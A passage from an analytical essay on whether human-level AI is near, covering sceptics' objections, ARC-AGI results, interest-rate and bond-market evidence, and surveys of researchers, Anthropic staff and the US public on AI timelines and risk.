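Several prominent researchers think it does. Demis Hassabis has said that one or two more breakthroughs may be necessary, though his company uses all these methods and he gives fairly early dates for AGI. LeCun thinks the whole approach is wrong for human-level intelligence, and Marcus has doubted for years that language models can be made reliable. Between them, they point to five main gaps.

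**Learning after deployment.** A company fixes a model's internal settings before releasing it, so the model starts every task with the abilities it had on its first day, while a new employee gets better at her job over months. Hassabis ranks continual learning high among the abilities still missing. One reply is that a model can learn within a task and write down what it finds, as Astra did in the ARC games when it invented a compact notation for the rules and its plans. Companies also release better models every few months.

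This reply is only partly convincing. ARC-AGI-3 tests very quick learning, since people who completed a game typically took about eight minutes. Written notes can record that a lever opens a door, but it is less clear that they can replace a year of experience with a particular client or machine. And when a company retrains a model, its staff decide what the model learns.

OpenAI's experiment raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% without any new principle, which shows that poor memory can hold a model back considerably and that engineers can sometimes fix it with little effort. But a summary leaves things out, and the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what will matter. That choice is easier in a short game with fixed rules than in a project that lasts for months.

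Marcus's most persistent complaint is that language models make confident mistakes that a competent person would not. METR's figures support him to some extent, because the tasks models complete 50% of the time are much longer than those they complete 80% of the time. Supporters of present methods answer that people make mistakes too, and that a model can try again wherever a computer can check its work, as in programming. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that today's reasoning models can automate any field where such checks exist and the model already has enough knowledge. It adds that human reasoning does not have these limits. If that is correct, the gap is widest in work like management or medical judgement, where nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was right.

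The sceptics' case has weakened most on learning from few examples, which was Chollet's original point. On the adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. However, the score counts only experience of the game itself. Chollet's definition also counts everything the model learned beforehand, which includes far more text than anyone could read and possibly thousands of similar games. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra practised on such games. On the standard harness, Astra also cost about $475 a game, compared with about $13 for a human tester before bonuses.

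LeCun makes the same objection using driving. He says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while engineers have spent years collecting data for self-driving cars. People usually reply that a fair comparison would also count the 17 years the teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move. It would, but the teenager still did not need millions of hours of driving in those years.

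**Physical skill.** LeCun argues that text captures little of the world, and that a machine needs a model of how things behave, learned largely from seeing and acting. Robots still can't do much of what an ordinary person does in a kitchen. ARC doesn't test physical skill, because its designers made the games turn-based so that quick reactions wouldn't matter. Human-level intelligence, as defined here, covers only intellectual work, so a machine could reach it without physical skill. But a forecast that AI will do *all* our work can come true only with capable robots.

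Learning over long periods seems the most serious of the five gaps, since much paid work depends on it and no ARC test measures it. Developers may still find a way to train it, as they did with reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental limit. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AGI needs deep scientific discoveries, that these could easily take decades and that nothing suggests they are close. But a discovery may come with little warning, just as ARC scores in mid-2024 gave no sign that o3 was six months away.

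### What sceptics got wrong

Sceptics have also underestimated AI outside mathematics. On a podcast in January 2022, LeCun said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023.

ARC Prize made a similar mistake more recently. Before it launched ARC-AGI-3, it expected that AI might complete the games but would need many more moves than people, so efficiency would still separate the two. It now says that once the leading models understand a game, they generally play about as efficiently as people. Chollet's forecast of "about one year" was also a little too slow, since Astra reached 99.9% on the adapter harness after seven months.

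Chollet wrote in 2019 that no *existing* technique could approach ARC. That remained roughly true for five years, so his claim does not belong on this list of failed predictions. His view that pretraining alone would not be enough has also held up. The predictions that failed were about particular tasks, while those that held up were about a particular method, and companies had moved on to another method by the time anyone could check them.

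The failed predictions give little reason to think that nothing is missing, because a list of abilities can leave out those that nobody has learned to test. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived", and Marcus answered that he had given "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Marcus was right about that, but Forrester also makes a fair objection to him: several of the ten requirements for AGI in a bet Marcus made look more like requirements for superintelligence. A sceptic who requires that much can be right for a long time that AGI has not arrived, without telling us when AI will match ordinary people.

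### What researchers said about scaling

The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum also says that most AI experts doubt that scaling up language models could lead to AGI. The best-known evidence for this kind of claim is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

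The question asked whether one route to AGI would work and did not mention a date, though people often cite the result as a vote against early AGI. Hassabis could answer "unlikely", because he thinks a breakthrough or two may be missing, and still expect AGI around 2030. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "current approaches" are and what counts as scaling them. The ARC results give good support to an answer of "unlikely" if the respondent had only pretraining in mind, but that answer is a much stronger claim if it also covers reasoning models.

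The survey is still evidence against part of the assumption. Three-quarters of a fairly large group of researchers did not believe the methods they knew would be enough, and a forecaster who relies on those methods alone should explain why the researchers were wrong. But they answered before Astra and before either of the newer ARC tests had produced high scores, so some may have changed their minds since. Cybernews published a more recent survey in October 2026, but it is too small to show whether they have.

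## Interest rates: do investors act on the assumption?

Unlike researchers answering a survey, investors lose money if they misjudge the future, so some economists look to market prices for evidence that people believe the assumption. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the price to watch is the long-term real interest rate, meaning what a lender earns each year after inflation. They reasoned that it should be high whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People have little reason to save for 20 years from now if they expect to be much richer by then, and no reason if they expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders.

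### The formula and two examples

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic version of the post, start from a standard equation. They count the risk of death as part of impatience. Written separately, it gives approximately:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *g*/*σ*

- *r* is the real interest rate.
- *ρ* is impatience, the extra return people want for waiting a year even if they will be no richer by then.
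- *δ* is the chance that humanity dies out in a given year.
- *g* is the yearly growth in what people consume.
- *σ* measures how willing people are to consume more in some years and less in others. If it is low, expected growth raises the rate a lot.

For a rough calculation, Chow and colleagues set *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1. With growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% annual risk of extinction, the rate is 1 + 5 + 2 = 8%.

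Few investors are certain of either outcome, so the table adds two milder beliefs.

| What investors expect for the next ten years | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth, no risk of extinction | 3% |
| 10% growth | 11% |
| 2% growth, 5% risk of extinction each year | 8% |
| 2% growth, 10% risk of extinction over the whole decade | about 4% |
| A 10% chance of 10% growth, otherwise 2% | about 3.6% |

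The fourth row uses Hubinger's 10% estimate of the risk from AI. If every investor accepted this estimate, the ten-year rate would rise by only about one percentage point. The method can therefore detect near-certainty of upheaval among investors much more easily than serious worry about it.

### The evidence from past rates

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates mainly with inflation-linked government bonds. The payments on these bonds rise with consumer prices, so their yields (yearly returns at the current price) measure real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

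They also compared real rates with professional forecasters' ten-year growth forecasts, using data from up to 89 countries. Each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate roughly half a point higher. By that estimate, an 8-point rise in growth, from 2% to 10%, would add about 4 points to the real rate.

Expected growth accounted for little of the variation in real rates, though, at most 27% in the sample of inflation-linked bonds and about 1% in the larger sample. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that causes either global growth above 30% a year or human extinction, and they answer that its effect on rates would be large enough to outweigh all other influences. That is plausible if investors foresee it. But these data cover decades of ordinary growth, so they can't show whether investors would recognise something unprecedented.

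The evidence on the risk of death comes from individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, although these people expected the world to continue after their deaths.

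In January 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were radically underestimating how soon it would come. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) used the same argument. It gave the 30-year real rate as 1.6% that May, and called the one-year rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. Using the one-year rate this way is a mistake, because it reflects expectations for only one year and is compatible with AGI in 2030.

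Low rates also don't show whether investors doubt that human-level AI is coming or doubt that it would raise growth much. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth in the late 2040s to be only about one percentage point higher if AI progress was rapid. An investor who agrees with them could be sure that human-level AI is coming and still lend at an ordinary rate.

### Bond yields around model releases

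Many things affect the level of interest rates, so Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) looked at how rates change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, revised in July 2026, examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The study uses government bonds because they have no direct connection to AI, whereas a rise in an AI company's shares might only mean that investors expect the company to make money.

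They measured how yields moved from six weeks before each release to six weeks after it, then repeated the analysis with three weeks on each side. To see whether chance could explain the result, they compared it with results for 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the drop lasted for at least six weeks after the release. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time with the shorter window and 13% with the longer one, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming.

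Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether the forecast date for general AI on the website Metaculus moved earlier or later. It moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group and did not change significantly around the second. So bond prices seem to respond to news of faster AI progress, but in the opposite direction to what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts.

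If the standard theory is taken at face value, each release made investors expect *less* growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or abundance so great that money stops mattering). The economics blog Marginal Revolution read an earlier version of the study that way, and in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) it answered "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do "take seriously" the possibility of economy-wide effects, because otherwise the releases would not move these bonds at all.

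The face-value reading implies very odd beliefs. Over the 30 releases, investors would have lowered their expected annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. Alternatively, they would have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by almost 3 percentage points. That estimate would then have been almost 3% or higher in late 2022, and by the formula the real rate should have been above 3%, but the ten-year rate was 1.6%.

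Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large too, and discuss three other explanations:

- **Uneven gains.** AI may enrich people who own shares while those who buy safe bonds expect to earn less. The second group then saves more, and yields fall even though the economy as a whole is growing faster.
- **More saving by the rich.** If the gains go mainly to wealthy households, which save a large share of what they get, more money is looking for somewhere safe.
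- **Safer government debt.** Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that the falling yields may not be bad news for growth. Faster growth would improve the government's finances, so lenders would accept a lower return. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against a US default.

The first explanation is a problem for the whole method, because the formula describes a single average person. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the economist Caleb Maresca assumed that AI income will go to people in proportion to the wealth they hold when AI arrives. In his model, people compete to build up wealth beforehand, and interest rates rise substantially. In a 2026 paper that Andrews and Farboodi cite, he showed how AI could instead lower rates by moving wealth towards people who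 hold risky assets. An observer who doesn't know how the gains will be shared can't tell whether a falling rate means optimism or pessimism about AI.

According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields fall around releases of models that companies keep to themselves but rise around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors may expect freely available models to spread the gains more widely, though the study can't confirm that this explains the difference.

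### Real interest rates in late 2026

The ten-year real rate rose slightly over roughly the same period as the 30 releases, to 1.84% at a government bond sale in November 2025 (Enna, 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*). If each release had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 percentage points, the total drop would have been 3 points, so either the effects faded or something else offset them.

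Over the following year, it rose by one percentage point. A sale of inflation-linked US bonds on 19 November 2026 brought a real yield of 2.90%, the highest for that type of sale since July 2002, according to the German report *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). The 30-year real rate was 3.19% on 23 November, twice its level in May 2023, the financial site Aktiencheck reported in *US-Anleihen* (2026).

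The 2023 argument started from low rates, and rates are no longer low. But 3.19% is close to what the formula gives for an ordinary economy with 2% growth and no risk of extinction. Someone who buys a 30-year inflation-linked bond at that rate and reinvests the interest at the same rate will have about 2.6 times as much purchasing power in 2056. If the economy grew by 10% a year, it would be 17 times larger by then, so her investment would have grown far less than the economy. The ten-year rate was also much higher in January 2000, at 4.41%, than it is now.

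It is almost certainly a coincidence that the one-point rise matches what the formula predicts if investors had gone from ignoring extinction to accepting Hubinger's 10%. A quarter-point of the rise came in four trading days in November, when, according to another *US-Anleihen* (2026) article, investors came to expect larger interest-rate rises from the Federal Reserve. *The Weekly Spread* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reported that consumer prices had just risen faster than economists forecast for the third month running. Government decisions also affect yields. In August, when the Treasury said it would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds, 30-year yields briefly fell by about 0.09 points, nearly as much as the average effect of a model release (Enna (2026), in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*).

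AI can also raise rates without anyone believing in human-level intelligence. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for the same savings, and Asianet Newsable noted that many technology firms were still raising more money. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, models a boom in which optimism about AI pushes up the real rate while companies build, and the rate ends up lower once the new capital is in place. So a high rate in 2026 could simply reflect the amount of construction. Even specialists disagree about the direction. According to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), Federal Reserve policymakers have debated what AI does to interest rates, and PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* argues that it may lower them for some years by increasing demand for safe assets. (PIMCO is a large bond investor and gains if people agree.)

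### Whether believers can move the price

Interest rates reflect what people with money expect, and those people can be wrong. Economists usually trust prices because anyone who knows better can profit by betting against a mistaken price, and such bets correct it. This could work for a growth explosion. If the 30-year real rate jumped from 3% to 11%, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose almost 90% of its value, so someone who had bet against it would make a large profit. She could profit as soon as other investors changed their minds, even if the machines hadn't arrived yet. But they might take years to do so, and her money could run out first.

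Readers of the LessWrong copy of *AGI and the EMH* objected that people who expect human-level AI soon own too little capital to move prices. That objection was strong in early 2023, but it is weaker now that warnings such as Coxon's have reached a huge audience, including people who manage other people's savings. If those managers have heard the case and still lend for 30 years at 3.19%, most of them probably don't find it convincing.

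Unlike a bet on explosive growth, a bet on extinction pays nobody once the event happens. An investor who expects extinction can profit only if others become afraid before then. Otherwise she can only spend her savings and whatever she can borrow, and no bank will lend her much for that. Interest rates would rise noticeably only if very many ordinary savers did the same. Low rates are therefore better evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth than that they don't expect extinction.

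Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the interest rate could stay low even during an enormous boom. AI might create new products that people want so much that they keep saving for them, however rich they become. A treatment that adds decades to life would be one example.

### What spending on AI reveals

Investment in AI appears to support the opposite conclusion from bonds. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter infer from this spending and industry forecasts that the firms expect high economic growth, though with great uncertainty.

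A rough calculation suggests that the firms' spending could pay off without human-level AI. Two years of it comes to about $1.1 trillion. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10% a year, the firms need about 30% of the total each year, or $340 billion, on top of running costs. That is a little over 1% of the US economy, and the firms also sell abroad. Acemoglu's estimate of AI's benefits would not comfortably support this, since a productivity gain of 0.66% is worth about $200 billion a year in the United States and customers would keep part of it. But the firms need only a tiny fraction of what machines that could do every job would be worth, and software that many office workers use daily could bring in enough.

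The firms may not even think they are likely to earn the money back. A company that gives human-level AI only a 10% chance can sensibly invest in it if success would pay more than ten times the cost. Another may invest mainly because it fears losing its customers to a rival that invests.

Share prices are no easier to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that a company could build transformative AI and still earn little from it, for instance if a government took it over, and that higher interest rates would reduce the present value of any future profits. The investors who rushed to buy Anthropic's shares in November 2026 can't have thought that extinction by 2030 was likely, since the shares would then be worthless. But they could have accepted Hubinger's 10%, because a risk of that size reduces the shares' value by only about a tenth. Some may have been buying a stake in the first human-level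 machine and others a stake in a popular coding assistant, and the share price doesn't distinguish between them.

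## Surveys in which the answer changes with the question

Economists have to infer investors' beliefs from prices, while survey researchers can ask people directly what they expect to happen and when. But people can give very different answers to questions that seem to mean the same thing. AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, found an example of this in its surveys of published AI researchers.

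### Two dates for human-level AI from the same researchers

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions have hardly changed, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the results from different years are fairly easy to compare.

Some respondents estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which requires machines to beat people at every task. Others estimate when full automation of labour will be possible, which requires machines to beat people at every occupation. In 2016, most respondents got the HLMI question and a subset got the automation question, according to Grace and colleagues.

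The table shows when respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of each. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, when the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported them. The full-automation dates for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines could do every occupation | Gap |
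|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, and it could be earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation.

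The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation shrank from 77 years in 2016 to 56 in 2024, but it grew as a ratio. Respondents in 2016 put full automation 2.7 times as far away as HLMI (122 years against 45), and respondents in 2024 put it about four times as far away (74 years against 18).

The gap is so large partly because of how AI Impacts combines the answers. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers are sure that something will happen by 2050, and the other 40 are sure that it will take until 2150. The average passes 50% by 2050. If 15 people move to the second group, the average doesn't pass 50% until 2150. So a gap of 56 years means that the second question makes many people less confident, not that a typical researcher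 would add 56 years on hearing it.

### Why the dates differ

In machine learning, a "task" is often a well-defined test, such as translating a sentence, while an occupation also involves deciding what to do next and dealing with colleagues. A researcher may therefore read "every task" as "every test". She could then, without contradicting herself, expect machines to do every task long before they can do a whole job. The definition doesn't suggest this narrow reading, since running a hospital is also a task.

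*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, makes the 2023 gap look more natural than it is. It reports the gap but defines HLMI as ordinary human performance in most professions, whereas AI Impacts asked about every task. The lower bar comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, whose respondents gave a median date of 2040. Under that definition a gap would be expected, since machines should manage most professions before they manage all of them.

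The instructions also differ, because only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. This difference would produce the gap only if respondents expected a great deal of disruption. If the chance of full automation by 2098 were 80% without any disruption, respondents would have to see a 37.5% chance of a disruption that prevents it to bring the overall chance down to 50% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

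When the occupations question comes first, people start by giving dates for several specific jobs, which may remind them how much real jobs involve. The 2016 answers allow a partial test of this idea. The table shows how many years away respondents put a 50% chance of each development, grouped by where they took their first degree.

| What machines can do | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 74 years | 30 years |
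| A surgeon's job | 41 years | 31 years |
| An AI researcher's job | 124 years | 109 years |
| Every occupation | 169 years | 104 years |

Both groups put the automation of AI research at least 50 years after machines that can do every task, although AI research is itself a task. Respondents who had studied in Asia even put it later than the automation of every occupation, which is impossible, though the difference of five years may be due to chance. So asking about one hard job is enough to get a late date. But naming a job doesn't always have this effect, since the dates for surgeons are earlier than those for HLMI or about the same. The respondents knew much more about AI research than about surgery, and may have seen more clearly what a machine would have to do. They may also have liked to think that they would be hard to replace.

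A question about labour might also make people think of unions, laws and wary customers, which delay the use of machines. The HLMI question, quoted in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and the occupations question both include an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may ignore it, but in 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to drive trucks within 10 to 13 years and work in retail within 10 to 20, so they were not adding several decades to the forecast for every job to allow for slow adoption.

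Researchers may resist the conclusion that machines will be able to do everyone's job, including their own. This is harder to test, but respondents do not seem to avoid unwelcome conclusions in general, since about half give extinction or a comparable outcome at least a 10% chance.

Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey say it is unclear why the gap is so large, and that the definitions and the wording may both contribute. The explanation with the most support in the data is that respondents were thinking about particular jobs. AI Impacts could test this properly by asking half the respondents about full automation without mentioning any jobs first.

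### Which date to use

Journalists and researchers have reported the HLMI dates far more often than the later ones, according to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* This reanalysis merges the two questions into a single estimate, partly because separate results let people pick the one that suits them. No respondent gave the merged date as an answer, but it is less misleading than the earlier date alone. Full automation more closely matches the claim that AI will do all our work, and most people now working will have stopped long before 2098. Even 2042 is later than "a decade or so" from now, so neither date supports the assumption in its usual form.

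Grace and colleagues also got different forecasts from two logically equivalent questions. They asked some people for the year by which human-level AI would have a given probability of arriving, and others for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. They averaged the two sets of forecasts because earlier research gave no clear guidance on which version is more accurate.

For the latest wave, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, or 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate had been 21% in 2016 and 15% in 2023. One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently.

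In 2016 Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving the subject out of the invitation. They also found that respondents were similar to non-respondents in seniority, citations, gender and country. That rules out some kinds of bias but cannot show whether the two groups had the same opinions about AI. A biased sample could shift both dates but would not explain the gap between them, because respondents were randomly assigned their questions.

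The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The answers also date from the month that OpenAI announced o3, before most of the progress that later led the AI 2027 group to bring its dates forward.

### Extinction and the form of the question

In the same wave, researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Hubinger's 10% was for the death of all humans within ten years. The researchers' question had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive, so their median is not direct support for his estimate.

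Researchers answer very differently when the question doesn't suggest the danger. Portfolio mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words. Both results can be true, because a researcher may see a 10% chance of catastrophe at some point and still worry more about the spread of false information. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents considered false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

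People sometimes report a survey's answer as if it answered a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism in which titotal played an important part, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who is certain that AI will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios might expect 23% of her colleagues to choose the rapid one, without thinking that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress.

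### Anthropic's survey of the public and its own staff

In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, and Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in October.

Respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, explains that the question concerned only what would be technically possible, not whether companies would use AI for these tasks. Respondents with jobs also estimated how much of their own working time AI could cover.

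| Expected by 2030 | United States | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% of adults | 91% |
| AI can do at least 80% of the respondent's present work | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of the respondent's working time that AI could cover | 28% | 75% |

Many Americans therefore seem to expect AI to match the greatest scientists but not to do their own jobs. If workers think like other adults, at least 34% of them expect the discovery but do not expect AI to do 80% of their work.

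The respondents' answers may be consistent. A single discovery in one field would satisfy the first question, and an AI that could make it might be unable to repair a roof. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, so some respondents may have thought that AI had nearly done this already. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 内部调查*, people in trades, production and transport expected AI to take over the smallest share of their work. The 80% threshold is also high, so a nurse who expects AI to be able to do 60% of her work is not counted in the 5%.

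Physical work cannot explain the whole difference. Americans in computing, engineering and science, who do much of their work at a computer, gave an average answer of 33%, and those among them who regularly use AI gave 40%, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. The published averages don't show how many of these people also expect a Nobel-level discovery, but anyone who expects one must think either that such a discovery is easier than it sounds or that ordinary technical work is harder than it sounds. This resembles the AI Impacts result, in which people expected a very broad ability sooner than the automation of real jobs.

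In AI research, knowing a job well doesn't always make people doubt that a machine could do it. Although respondents in the 2016 AI Impacts survey thought their own job would be among the last to be automated, the median Anthropic employee expects AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030.

The public and the staff largely agree about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each group thinks it can already design, run and publish a scientific study. But nine in ten of the staff think it will be able to by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of Americans think AI will never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of the staff. In Williams's terms, most of the public disagrees with the staff about speed, and a sizeable minority also rejects the direction.

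### How far to trust the Anthropic figures

Morning Consult drew its sample from people who had signed up for online surveys, so adults who don't use the internet are missing. Sacher and colleagues also left out those who answered "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% of the public depending on the question. Counting them lowers the share who expect a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. The staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions.

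In late September, Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults and found that 44% expected such a discovery. The rise is probably too large to be due to chance. Between the two surveys, OpenAI had released Astra and Coxon had published his warning, so public opinion may be sensitive to a few weeks of news.

Anthropic has an interest in the results because it sells AI and its value depends on what people expect from future models. Its employees also chose to work there, and someone who thought AI was about to stall would be less likely to apply. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the report, says the company published the research because it is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its experience may show what will happen elsewhere. The staff have access to unreleased models and large budgets for using them, so they are well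 placed to describe what AI can do inside an AI company, but the 91% figure is not an independent forecast. This objection applies less to the public's answers, which an outside firm collected, though the questions were still part of Anthropic's study.

Among both the staff and US workers, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups do not have different theories of the labour market. ITHome reports that most of the staff expect unemployment above 12% in 2030, within the range Amodei forecast, while most US workers expect 8% or less. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed reasoned differently, expecting only 6% unemployment even if AI progress was rapid.

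According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 95% of the staff expect Anthropic to employ more people within a year. This is compatible with the previous expectation, despite the apparent tension, because a growing company can hire while AI takes over much of the work, and one year is much shorter than four.

Sacher and colleagues also calculated how fast the economy would grow if each person's answers were right. They got 5.4% in 2030 for the median US adult and 17.1% for the median employee. US growth was 2.2% last year. The calculated figures depend on Anthropic's economic model as well as on the answers, so it would be wrong to report that Americans expect 5.4% growth.

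### Asking the same people about extinction, jobs and dates

Polls of the public rarely ask the same people about extinction, job losses and AI timelines. Anthropic (2026) asked about the first two in a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally, then rated how worried they were. Job loss ranked first, with 64% at least somewhat worried. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, 27% were worried about a rogue AI destroying civilisation.

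A month earlier, YouGov had asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely (SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026)). Concern is unlikely to have halved within weeks, so the form of the question probably explains most of the difference. The Yahoo poll asked for a likelihood, while Anthropic asked what worried people personally. Someone may think AI will probably destroy humanity centuries from now and not worry about it. People may also mean different things by "somewhat likely", with one using it for a 10% chance and another for 60%.

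Neither of these questions covered when the harm would happen. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey that did specify a period, 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. That is only the weak claim about work, and AI experts were more divided on it.

Worry is also a poor guide to how capable people think AI will become. In the Anthropic survey of 2025, 54% of those who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it. Yet in the August 2026 survey, 56% of regular users at work thought AI would be able to do at least seven of the eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of people who had never used it. People who use AI more seem to expect more of it and fear less for jobs, although the kind of person who takes up AI early may account for both.

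In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed only 103 AI researchers, asking about dates, methods and danger together. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a lower bar than HLMI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Nearly 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

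About two-thirds of respondents thought AGI had arrived or would arrive within five years, yet 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of respondents must have held both views, and most of them presumably expected the breakthrough soon. With so few respondents, each percentage could be off by up to ten points even if the sample were random. About 6% also said that superintelligence already exists, which suggests that some were using the terms loosely. Still, the overlap suggests that some of the AAAI respondents who doubted current approaches may also have expected AGI soon.

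## Why the assumption is challenged in some claims and not in others

Survey researchers rarely ask the same people about extinction, jobs and dates, so their results can't show whether people question the assumption more readily in one kind of claim than in another. The public arguments over the four claims and *AI 2027* are better evidence.

| Claim | Does it need the assumption? | Does its author state it? | Who challenged it, and on what ground |
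|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2016: AI threatens many jobs, but superintelligence should have little effect on policy | Not for the jobs | No, both reports call human-level machines unlikely within 20 years | OECD researchers disputed the 47% because jobs consist of many tasks; Hibbard thought the White House underestimated AI |
| Munk debate, 2023: AI research poses an existential threat | It needs very capable AI, but no date or method | Not in the motion, though its supporters gave dates | LeCun doubted the methods and Mitchell the date |
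| Amodei, 2025: half of entry-level office jobs could go by 2030 | No, but models must keep improving | In part, since he gives a date | Mostly economists, over adoption, new jobs and the lack of losses so far |
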